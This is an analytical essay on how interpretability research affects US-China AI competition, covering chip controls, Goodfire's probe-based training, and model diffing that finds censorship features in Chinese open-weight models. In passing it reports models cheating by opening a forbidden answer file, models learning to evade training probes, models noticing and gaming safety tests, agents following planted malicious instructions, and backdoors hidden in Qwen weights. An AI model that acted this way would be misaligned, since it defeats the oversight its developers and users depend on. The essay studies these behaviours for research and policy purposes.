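The second column of results is more accurate for very long texts, where attention accounts for most of the computing. The comparison is rough because Ho and colleagues measured the computing needed to train models, and the computing needed to run them may fall at a different pace. Several of the gains linked to interpretability, including StreamingLLM and DuoAttention, help only with running models.

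### When an equal gain favours the side with fewer chips

If both countries adopt the method, the ratio of their effective computing power stays the same. If American companies have a million chips and Chinese companies have 100,000, a 15 per cent efficiency gain gives them the equivalent of 1.15 million and 115,000 respectively. The ratio is still ten to one, but the absolute gap has grown.

The formula from Ho and colleagues gives a similar answer for training. Capability rises with the logarithm of computing, so an equal percentage saving raises both sides' capability by the same amount. A tenfold advantage in computing gives a lead of 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units of capability, both before and after the saving. At the frontier's recent pace of 0.55 units a year, that is about eight months.

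An equal gain can still help the side with fewer chips more, for instance when a task needs a fixed amount of computing. If a military planning service needs 110,000 chips before the gain, the Chinese side in the example can run it only afterwards, while the American side could run it all along. The side with fewer chips also benefits more when its rival has already met most of the demand for its own services. The rival has little use for extra capacity, while the side with fewer chips can serve customers it had been turning away.

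The method may also help the Chinese side more by saving memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read its memory), which US rules on chips for China limit along with processing power. Attention over long texts has to read a large store of keys and values, so it probably takes up a larger share of computing time on chips with slow memory. If that share is 60 per cent on the Chinese side and 40 per cent on the American one, the method raises Chinese throughput by 25 per cent and American throughput by 15 per cent. The ratio of American to Chinese throughput then falls from 10 to about 9.2.

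Efficiency gains may also favour the side with more chips. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that chip controls had become more important because DeepSeek had come close to the best American models, at least in some respects, at lower cost. Many people took the same result as evidence that the controls had failed. According to 404 Media, a technology news site, Amodei reasoned that American companies would soon copy the efficiencies and pull ahead again by combining them with far more chips. This argument holds as long as more computing keeps producing better models, and it is strongest for training. It applies less well to everyday services, where a cheap model that is good enough may win customers from a better one.

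### DeepSeek's own savings

DeepSeek has kept publishing efficiency methods, and its methods for long texts did not need interpretability. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes attention as the main computational bottleneck for extremely long texts. Its solution merges the stored keys and values of every m tokens into one entry. Each new token then draws on only k of the merged entries, plus some recent tokens that are left uncompressed. If m were 4 and k were 1,000, a token at the end of a million-token text would draw on 1,000 of the 250,000 merged entries, plus those recent tokens, while ordinary attention would use all million tokens.

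In September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) introduced a 40-layer model that uses a newer version of this method in all but two layers. DeepSeek claims the model is more capable and cheaper to deploy. It says it compresses attention to reduce cost, and engineers can merge entries without knowing what any attention head or feature does. DeepSeek has also released code for the V4 method, so American companies can adopt it.

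The same model includes Engram, which does have a link to interpretability. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), which introduced Engram, starts from the observation that a language model has no simple way to look up a fact. Earlier studies of models' internals had found that, to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales", a model uses several layers to combine the words into one representation. Engram gives the model a table for looking up such phrases directly, which should free the early layers for other work and have much the same effect as making the model deeper.

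The researchers tested this idea with two interpretability tools. LogitLens, published in 2020 by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, feeds a middle layer's activations into the model's final output step to show which token the model would choose if it stopped there. Centered kernel alignment measures how similarly two layers represent the same inputs. These tools helped the researchers check an explanation of why Engram works. The findings about how layers build up a name may also have suggested the design, but the paper uses them to explain it, so they are weaker evidence of influence than the toy tasks behind H3. DeepSeek could probably have built Engram without either tool, though it would have known less about why it worked.

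### Chip controls in late 2026

The United States bars exports to China of Nvidia's most powerful chips, the Blackwell and Rubin generations, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Officials presumed that they would refuse licences for the older H200 until January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review. According to the law firm Pillsbury, chips qualify for this review only if their total processing performance (TPP, the regulators' measure of a chip's power) is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to American customers, and buyers must screen out unauthorised remote users.

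By May, BIS had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, according to a congressional committee cited in the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked for more than 3.4 million. Approval doesn't guarantee a sale, because Beijing has held back imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. In November, when Nvidia stopped shipping H200s, about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to the Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

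These quantities are much larger than any gain interpretability has produced. A 15 per cent gain would be worth as much as the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong only if a country already had about 3.9 million of them.

The rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere that will give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of computing. This equals about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, which credits the conversion to TechCrunch. Linked data centres count together towards the limit, and operators already serving Chinese companies above it have 90 days to get a licence.

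A threshold that counts only hardware loosens as algorithms improve. On the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, a model that takes 4,500 chips to train today could be trained in the same number of days on 750 chips a year from now. To keep the threshold effective, officials would have to lower it regularly, whether or not anyone shared interpretability research.

Congress may soon go further. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Maggie Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (2026). One would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which would stop the president from simply licensing them. The others would require a way to track exported chips and restrict sales of chip-making equipment. None is law yet, but Congress has passed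 the defence bill every year for half a century.

Enforcement is a weak point. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October while on an American blacklist, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* repeats the report.

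### Do chip controls buy time for interpretability?

Amodei has also argued that chip controls help interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he describes a race between our ability to understand models and the models' power. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he expected interpretability to become a reliable way of diagnosing even very advanced models, like an MRI scan, within five to ten years. On these estimates, powerful AI would arrive first, perhaps by several years.

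Export controls would help by slowing China down. If democratic countries had a clear lead, they could use part of it to get interpretability ready before building the most powerful systems, and still stay ahead. Amodei believed that well-enforced controls could give them a lead of one or two years. Without controls, he expected the United States and China to reach powerful AI at the same time, and then neither would dare to slow down. Controls would also benefit his company, Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, but that does not make his argument wrong.

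By his own dates, if powerful AI arrived in 2027 and a two-year lead were spent entirely on waiting, interpretability would have until 2029 to mature, a year before the start of his five-to-ten-year estimate, which runs from 2030 to 2035. The plan works only if the field moves faster than that estimate. Anthropic hoped to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, but Google DeepMind's team has since given up full reverse-engineering as its goal.

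The argument also assumes that someone would use the lead to slow down, and Amodei himself raises the most serious doubt about this. In a footnote he says he is "quite skeptical" that companies even within democratic countries would do so, given how much money is at stake. He thinks truly compelling evidence of danger could make a slowdown just barely possible, and that interpretability is the most likely source of such evidence. Interpretability research would therefore have to partly succeed before it got the extra time it needs. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that export controls, transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough".

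Another reply is that controls may give a shorter lead than Amodei hopes, because they push China to make its own chips. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, a report by the Chinese state outlet Global Times, industry analyst Ma Jihua says a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the switch to domestic chips. Another analyst says Huawei's chips can already run many trained models. But telecom expert Xiang Ligang expects the gap between the best Chinese and American models to last "for quite some time", because large training clusters cost so much. Chinese critics therefore partly agree with Amodei that the controls preserve an American lead in training.

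Some Americans see interpretability as a source of that lead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* argues that faster progress in the field could help secure American leadership in AI, partly by making it safer to use advanced systems where mistakes have serious consequences. A government that took this view would have a reason to keep new results from China even if they did not reduce the computing power AI needs.

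A government that follows Amodei would want to know how much of the lead a shared project could use up. If China alone received the 15 per cent gain in the worked example, it would gain seven weeks at the slower rate of progress, or between 7 and 13 per cent of a lead of one to two years. To make up eight months, China would need about five such gains, each adding to the last and none available to American companies. A joint project, however, would normally give its results to both sides.

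## Is interpretability still pre-competitive now that companies sell it?

Most basic interpretability research is still pre-competitive, but companies have begun to use models' internals to train better products, and they are likely to compete on that work. This weakens the scientists' argument that American and Chinese researchers can share interpretability research because neither side expects to gain an advantage from it. The argument is weaker for training techniques than for basic tools, because a company gives away much less by publishing a general method for building probes than by revealing how it trains its next model.

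### What makes research pre-competitive

Rivals who share pre-competitive research still compete on what they build with the results. In 1987, for example, fourteen American chip makers founded Sematech to improve manufacturing methods they all needed, and they went on competing to sell chips. But the Defense Department helped pay for Sematech because American companies were losing ground to Japanese ones, so research that was pre-competitive among the companies was also part of the competition between the two countries.

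Interpretability's status as pre-competitive research depends on three things: whether anyone earns money from it, whether companies keep it secret, and whether it affects which companies win customers or which states gain power.

Whether interpretability is still pre-competitive depends mostly on whether it changes who wins. Earnings and secrecy don't prove that it does, because a company can earn money by supporting software that everyone has, and it can hide a result that turns out to be useless. They are still evidence, because a company that pays for research and then hides it probably expects an advantage from it.

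### Goodfire's business

The clearest financial evidence comes from Goodfire, a San Francisco company that sells interpretability tools. Goodfire began with a $7 million round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners. In April 2025, less than a year after its founding, it raised another $50 million from investors that included Anthropic, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). In February 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Goodfire gave no revenue figure with either of the larger rounds, so they reflect what investors expect the field to earn, not its current earnings.

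Goodfire's first product, Ember, let customers read and change the features inside a model. Its current product, Silico, adds an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on the customer's model. According to Verdantix, individual researchers can download Silico to a Mac, and companies can install it on their own infrastructure or buy consulting with it.

Goodfire's named customers and partners mostly want to understand or monitor a model. The Arc Institute used Goodfire's tools to find biological concepts in its DNA model, Evo 2. Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, worked with Goodfire on a model of how cells regulate their genes, and Goodfire says this revealed a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. The Japanese company Rakuten uses the tools for the more ordinary task of detecting personal data in several languages, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and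 model research tools*.

Goodfire claims on its Silico product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, that "the same internals that make a model interpretable make it more capable". This is a seller's claim, but it shows that Goodfire expects customers to pay for interpretability as a way to improve performance.

### How a research tool becomes a training tool

To use interpretability in training, a researcher finds a feature, or trains a probe, for a behaviour that the developer wants more or less of. The researcher then uses the feature or probe to choose the training data, to alter what the model learns from each text, or to score the model's answers. Training adjusts the weights, which changes the behaviour.

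Thomas McGrath, the company's chief scientist, gives an example in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Suppose that a developer trains a model on arithmetic problems solved in the voice of a pirate. The model gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate. To see this before it happens, McGrath's team uses a sparse autoencoder to split the effect of the text into features:

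score_i = average over tokens of z_i (d_i · g)

Here z_i is the strength of feature i at a token and d_i is its direction in the dictionary. The vector g comes from the training process and shows how the activation would have to change to reduce the model's error on the text. A high score means that training on the text would strengthen the feature.

Suppose a single token has g = (0.4, 0.6), using invented numbers. An arithmetic feature with direction (1, 0) and strength 2 would score 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. A pirate feature with direction (0, 1) and strength 1.5 would score 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The text would therefore teach pirate speech at least as strongly as arithmetic.

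The developer could drop texts that score high for pirate speech. In June 2026, Goodfire published research on predicting what a dataset will teach a model before training starts. The developer could also try to block the pirate part of each update. McGrath warns that simply deleting the pirate direction from the update fails, because the model learns another way to represent the same thing. He says other algorithms work and names some published methods that inspired them, such as gradient routing, but his essay does not describe Goodfire's own algorithms.

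### Training Gemma to make fewer false claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), all at Goodfire, used probes to score a model's answers. They were trying to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model. Checking long answers for hallucinations usually takes a stronger model with web search, which is expensive to do for every answer in a training run.

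Gemma answered questions from a set of about 20,000, on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more powerful Google model, picked out the checkable claims in the answers and looked them up on the web. The researchers used its verdicts to train two probes on Gemma's activations, one to locate claims in a text and one to estimate how likely each claim was to be false. The falsehood probe reached an AUROC of 94 per cent on text not used in training.

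When the falsehood probe flags a claim, Gemma has to maintain, retract or correct it and write a suitable passage. Two more probes, trained on Gemini's grades, score the retractions and the corrections. The reward for each attempt is

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

where the original Gemma rates legibility and relevance. An attempt rated 0.9 and 1, with a probe score of 0.7, would earn 0.63. Reinforcement learning then makes attempts with high rewards more likely.

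A model trained against a probe may learn to evade it without changing its behavior. To make this harder, the researchers ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it read the trained model's output, so the trained model couldn't raise its reward just by changing its own activations. After 360 training steps, the probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the frozen copy.

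The complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. Most of this gain, 35 points, came from inserting retractions and corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The retractions and corrections themselves contributed 13 points, and the trained model's own improvement 10. Similar monitoring of the original Gemma, without any training, cut hallucinations by roughly 30 per cent. The trained system's monitor caught only 56 per cent of the false claims, and the model handled 42 per cent of those badly.

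The savings were larger, since computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, while the team estimated that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. General ability hardly changed. MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and no other benchmark moved by more than a point. The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not simply learned to say less.

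Gemini graded the final results with the same procedure that had produced the training labels, so any consistent errors it made could go unnoticed, though the team also audited its grades by hand.

On 5 November 2026, Goodfire announced a related method for discouraging cheating. *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth's article for TIME, describes a test in which models solved maths puzzles with access to a file of answers they had been told not to open. After ordinary training, they opened it almost every time. Goodfire used a probe to penalise cheating during training and says this sharply reduces the tendency, but it has tried the method only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems.

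### Use inside the large AI companies

The best-documented use of interpretability at the large AI companies is monitoring. According to Booth, Anthropic uses probes as guardrails that flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. Prasad and colleagues cite two January 2026 papers on such systems, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* and Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*. These systems use probes alongside powerful language models. A probe needs little extra computation because it reuses activations that the monitored model computes anyway, so the company can save the more computationally demanding checks for doubtful cases.

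Alibaba used autoencoder features to stop Qwen from putting Chinese words into English answers, so Chinese companies also use interpretability on their products. OpenAI's use is less visible. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had recently held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. The talks suggest that OpenAI thinks interpretability might give a company an advantage, though they don't prove that it does. If OpenAI bought Goodfire, other AI companies could lose a supplier.

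### What companies still publish

Companies still publish a good deal of this work. Prasad and colleagues explained their method in enough detail for others to attempt it, and Goodfire put many of the model's answers online. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) presents probes for detecting reward hacking (cheating to get a high score). It was published with a full paper on the website that advertises Silico. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba have released autoencoders or software that anyone can use.

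Cammarata's most striking claim is also public. In an essay published on 15 October 2026, he argues that many neurons that seem to have mixed meanings have one main meaning. An often-cited example responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, and he argues that its main meaning is pointed shapes. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, but he now estimates from a random sample of 500 that about 70 per cent have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. His preliminary figure for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B is about 90 per cent.

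Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that this approach can guarantee a complete picture, because neurons may mean something different in combination. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *I Can See Everything* that the old and new figures are not directly comparable. Even so, a secretive company would have had good reason to withhold such a result. Goodfire probably gained more by publishing it, since a company that sells expertise can attract customers and staff with its papers.

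McGrath wrote that Goodfire expects to release "substantial amounts" of its work on interpretability methods, which leaves room to withhold some. A company that uses probes in its products can also publish the general method without releasing the probes or the data used to build them.

A patent makes a method public but lets its owner stop others from using it, so published research can still be commercially closed. Patents are a poor guide to recent changes, however, because patent offices normally publish applications about 18 months after filing. Most applications filed since the middle of 2025 are still confidential.

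### Applying the test

The answers differ from one kind of work to another.

| Kind of work | Does anyone earn money from it? | Do companies keep it secret? | Does it change who wins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic findings about how models work | Indirectly, through funding and reputation | Mostly not | Rarely so far |
| Software for examining models | Yes | Some is free and some is sold | Little, since alternatives are free |
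| Probes that guard a product | Indirectly, by making the product cheaper to protect | The methods are often public, the probes probably not | A little |
| Training on internal signals | Companies have begun to sell it | Partly | Possibly, if it works on frontier models |

Basic findings and general software still look pre-competitive, even though people earn money from them. Training on internal signals may not be. Companies already compete on how accurate their models are, and a method that makes training for accuracy much cheaper could let one of them improve faster. The evidence for the method so far comes from small models and mostly from Goodfire itself. A government deciding what to share should therefore watch whether the large companies adopt the method and then stop publishing research on it.

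### Does commercial demand help safety?

Commercial demand could speed up research that is also useful for safety. When Goodfire raised its first funding round, it cited a 2024 McKinsey survey in which 44 per cent of business leaders reported at least one bad consequence of unintended model behaviour. Companies with that problem will pay for tools that find its cause, and those tools could also help find dangerous behaviour.

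Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* uses OpenAI's excessively flattering GPT-4o as an example. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before release that the model felt "off". Goodfire argues that with good debugging tools, they might have traced that impression to a specific change in behaviour and found its cause. McGrath adds that training gives the field a measure of progress it has lacked, because researchers can check whether their tools made a model learn what they intended.

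Customers mostly pay to fix failures they notice. A retailer will notice if its chatbot invents a refund policy, but it has no reason to pay for finding a hidden tendency that has never affected a sale. Such tendencies are among the faults that safety researchers most want to detect.

Using interpretability in training could also make it less useful as the independent check on finished models that Amodei hopes for. If developers trained the model with the same tools, a clean result may mean only that the model learned to satisfy them. McGrath suggests using quick tools in training and keeping slower, more thorough ones for testing. He concedes that this is hypothetical and that tools which share an assumption about how models store information may miss the same problems. The frozen copy of Gemma is encouraging, but Prasad and colleagues accept that a model might learn to evade the probe under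 further training.

### Interpretability as a national strength

Governments may care about interpretability even where companies don't compete on it. *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, says that advanced AI is hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake because developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a programme on interpretability, control of AI systems and resistance to attack. The National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI, would take part.

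The closest Chinese counterpart is probably the National Natural Science Foundation's programme on explainable and generalisable AI methods. This science programme has no obvious military purpose, but its title refers to "next-generation" AI, so its aims go beyond safety. The Chinese government could also benefit in the way the US government hopes to, since armed forces in either country would be more willing to rely on a model whose failures they could predict.

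Interpretability research can change who wins the competition between the United States and China even if it earns no money. Much will depend on the terms of US government funding. If DARPA funds the work as fundamental research, American scientists can normally publish it, and Chinese laboratories can read it. If DARPA's contracts require approval before publication, some American researchers will have results they are not allowed to share, even with their existing collaborators in China.

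## What can a state learn by examining a rival's open-weight models on its own?

A state that examines a rival's open-weight models can learn how they handle particular subjects, and sometimes which internal features are responsible. It learns much less about the services built on those models, the rival's unreleased models, or the developers' intentions. The best published evidence for this comes from studies of Chinese models.

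Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can study the model with probes, autoencoders and steering, without the developer's permission or knowledge. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue in The Wire China that this is a rare advantage in US-China relations, because researchers anywhere can check an open-weight model against a standard without trusting its developer.

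### Comparing two models

An examiner could train a sparse autoencoder on the rival's model, but would then have to sort through tens of thousands of features, most of them probably common to all language models. Researchers narrow the search by comparing the model with another, a method called model diffing. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, is the most detailed comparison of American and Chinese models. It compares Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a small model that DeepSeek built on Qwen3-8B.

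They ran the same texts through both models, half of them web pages and half chatbot conversations, and recorded the activations in a middle layer. The models cut text into tokens differently, so the researchers had to match up the corresponding stretches. This gave them 100 million pairs of activations, on which they trained a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activations of two models from one dictionary. Each feature i has a direction in model A and another in model B, and the lengths of the two directions show which model uses the feature more:

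R_i = ‖d_i^A‖ / (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

If the lengths are 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.9 and the feature belongs mostly to model A. An R of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally.

An ordinary crosscoder is bad at finding differences, because a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both models at once and training therefore favours it. Even among the 500 features that leaned furthest towards Llama, R averaged only 0.89. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore split the dictionary into features for A alone, features for B alone and shared features. Apart from a correction term, training minimises

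L = ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖²

where x̂_A may draw only on A's own features and the shared ones, and x̂_B only on B's own and the shared ones.

An automated system then labelled the features, and the researchers steered the models with those whose labels looked concerning. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. When the researchers suppressed a feature they called "CCP alignment" (for the Chinese Communist Party), Qwen gave a more truthful answer, and when they amplified it, Qwen wrote propaganda. They called a feature in Llama "American exceptionalism" because amplifying it made the model assert American superiority. Suppressing it had no noticeable effect.

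To check whether each feature was exclusive to one model, they also trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's, steered both models with the same feature, and asked Claude Opus 4.1 to rate how similar the results were. Both features got the top score for exclusivity. On 30 test prompts, the American feature left Qwen's rating at 20 per cent, the lowest the scale allows, and the Chinese feature had almost no effect on Llama.

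The main findings seem fairly stable. According to Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), the CCP feature appeared in all five training runs and the American feature in four. Narrower features about Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad appeared in only two or three.

Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find the CCP feature, because earlier research had shown that a DeepSeek model refused CCP-related questions. Anthropic nevertheless presents it as the kind of "unknown unknown" that traditional testing can miss. The researchers were surprised by a feature in an American model, GPT-OSS-20B, that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Most of the features the method assigned to only one model did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only for finding candidates to investigate.

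The labels are also interpretations. The automated system labeled one GPT-OSS feature "OpenAI", but when the researchers amplified it, the model's output identified it as ChatGPT, which is a narrower meaning. Beijing might describe the feature in Qwen as compliance with Chinese law. And a feature that exists only in Qwen shows that Llama has no matching direction for the party's views, but Llama may still contain information about them.

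### Where censorship happens

A foreign government would expect Chinese models to avoid some subjects because of China's rule on "core socialist values", and could confirm this by asking the models about those subjects. Examining their internals helps to show how the avoidance works.

In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* and a companion paper, researchers asked each of four models 32 politically sensitive questions in Chinese. People then reviewed all 128 answers, each of which could fall into more than one category.

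| Model | Developer | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba | 94% propaganda, 3% accurate |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 78% propaganda, 41% evasive |
| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu, a Chinese company | 88% accurate, 12% refusals |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 59% evasive, 34% accurate |

Zhipu's model was the most accurate of the four, and Microsoft's evaded most of the questions. The sample is small, but it suggests that both the developer's choices and the country's laws matter.

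The companion paper, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), reports that linear probes could tell politically sensitive prompts from others in all four models. Because even probes trained on shuffled labels could score 100 per cent, the researchers used a stricter test, training each probe on all but one category of political question and testing it on the omitted category. Probes trained on the correct labels still scored between 93.8 and 99.0 per cent, while those trained on shuffled labels fell to chance.

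All four models therefore recognise sensitive subjects, but they differ in what they do next. A government that found a "Tiananmen detector" in a rival's model would not have shown censorship, because accurate models contain one too. It would also have to trace how the model gets from recognising the subject to answering. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that removing the relevant information from the activations changed the models' answers, while a control removal left the number of propaganda answers in Chinese unchanged at 29 out of 64. The direction that carried the information was different in each model, so an examiner would have to find it separately each time.

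DeepSeek's R1 models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an examiner can compare the two. For the 99 most frequently censored topics, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) counted the relevant keywords in R1's reasoning and in its final answer. The reasoning contained more in nearly every case, which suggests that R1 considered the subject and then left it out of the answer.

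A model's reasoning can also mislead an examiner. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports that a 70-billion-parameter R1 model stopped reasoning almost as soon as it began in 96 per cent of the refusals studied. But when the researchers forced it to stop reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three. The abrupt stop is a good sign that a refusal is coming but does little to cause it, so an examiner who relied on the correlation would have identified the wrong mechanism.

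An examiner might also want to find knowledge that a model withholds. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests ways of drawing out such knowledge, using Chinese models that are censored on political subjects. Models can also withhold knowledge of weapons, and practice on censored history could help examiners look for it.

### What the developer's training changed

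Comparisons can also reveal how a rival's training improved a model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version that DeepSeek had trained further on R1's reasoning. A sparse network trained to reproduce the difference between the two models' computations had about 5,600 features, or 2.4 per cent of its total, that made the model hesitate. Removing those features shortened the answers, often without making them less accurate. Shorter answers take less computing, so an examiner might learn how to run such models more efficiently as well as how they work.

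Goodfire went further and trained two sparse autoencoders on the full 671-billion-parameter R1 model, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes them as the first public sparse autoencoders for a true reasoning model or for any model that large. Because most independent researchers cannot run a model of that size, the release page, *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, also offers databases of the passages that activate each feature most strongly. Goodfire says that R1 differs in kind from models that don't reason step by step, and that steering it required new ideas. A government could afford the hardware, but it could not assume that methods developed on small models would work.

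Other countries can also examine open-weight models on their own. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) looked for reasoning features in DeepSeek's R1 family and reported that steering those features improved performance. They worked at Russian institutions, including the AI arm of Sber, a state-controlled bank. A developer that publishes weights for its customers therefore also makes them available to governments it may never have considered.

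### What government evaluators test

The US government has published several evaluations of Chinese models, almost entirely about their behaviour. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, on a test that used 190 questions, according to the security news site iHLS. It also found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

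That December CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7 per cent in English. *Detection Is Cheap* reports that the language of a question can change a model's answer without changing whether the model recognises the subject, which may explain the difference. That study did not include Kimi, so someone would have to examine Kimi's activations to check whether the same is true of it.

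CAISI could do this kind of work. To evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it ran the model on Nvidia chips in the cloud, so it had the weights and could have recorded every activation. Its report (CAISI, 2026) instead covers capability and cost. It puts the model about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested about two. Part of the difference between the estimates came from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, some of which are not public.

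Testing a model's answers makes sense for that purpose. No interpretability method can yet estimate how well a model writes software or breaks into a network, and benchmarks let CAISI treat open and closed models alike. But benchmarks are becoming less reliable for judging how a model will behave in use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models almost never noticed that they were being tested, but within months noticed nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional. Steering helped Anthropic study the same problem in Claude, and an examiner with the weights could try it on DeepSeek's model without DeepSeek's permission.

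The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned in a joint report in November that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may miss. They also found that these models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. American agencies therefore have a defensive reason to examine the models, regardless of what they might also learn about China.

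### What the downloaded file leaves out

The model a government downloads may differ from the service that people in the rival state use. Chinese chatbots probably have two layers of censorship, according to ChinaTalk. Developers train models to give acceptable answers, and a filter on the service checks questions and answers for forbidden words. The downloaded weights include the effects of training but not the filter.

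With open weights, researchers can separate the effects of a model's training from what the service adds by running their own copy and comparing its answers with the service's. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that found such differences for DeepSeek, but also found that R1's censorship persisted in local copies and carried over to models trained on its outputs. Training therefore accounts for at least part of the censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot separate these effects for a closed model, because they see only the combined result.

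Someone other than the rival may have altered the file that a state examines. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) quotes a Microsoft and Nvidia paper: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". Security researchers have hidden a backdoor in a copy of one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and others have planted one in the built-in memory of a newer Qwen model by changing a tiny share of its parameters. A government that examined a tampered copy could blame Beijing for a backdoor that a criminal planted. Microsoft and Nvidia advise users to check a file's cryptographic signature before testing its behaviour, to confirm that it is the file the developer published.

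Even a genuine copy doesn't show what the developer intended. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether the political features came from deliberate training or from the data. Data alone could probably produce something similar. Fortune (2026) describes research that took Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had seen little or no Chinese state media, and trained it further on 6,400 state-scripted news examples. It then gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80 per cent of the time. But these examples were concentrated, and the same articles scattered through a normal training set might have much less effect. A government that accused a developer of planting propaganda would need evidence about the training, which the weights do not contain.

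Unreleased models are the largest gap in what a state can learn this way. A company can publish one model and keep a stronger one, and armed forces have no reason to publish theirs. Most of the studies above also used small models, and Anthropic has not yet applied its comparison method to frontier models. A hidden feature found in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model is weak evidence about the models a Chinese ministry might be running.

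### The same findings can help a censor

Each of these studies could help the government whose models it examined. For example, an official could ask a developer to amplify the CCP feature in Qwen. Steering can be more precise than a keyword filter because it could change the tone of an answer without causing a conspicuous refusal.

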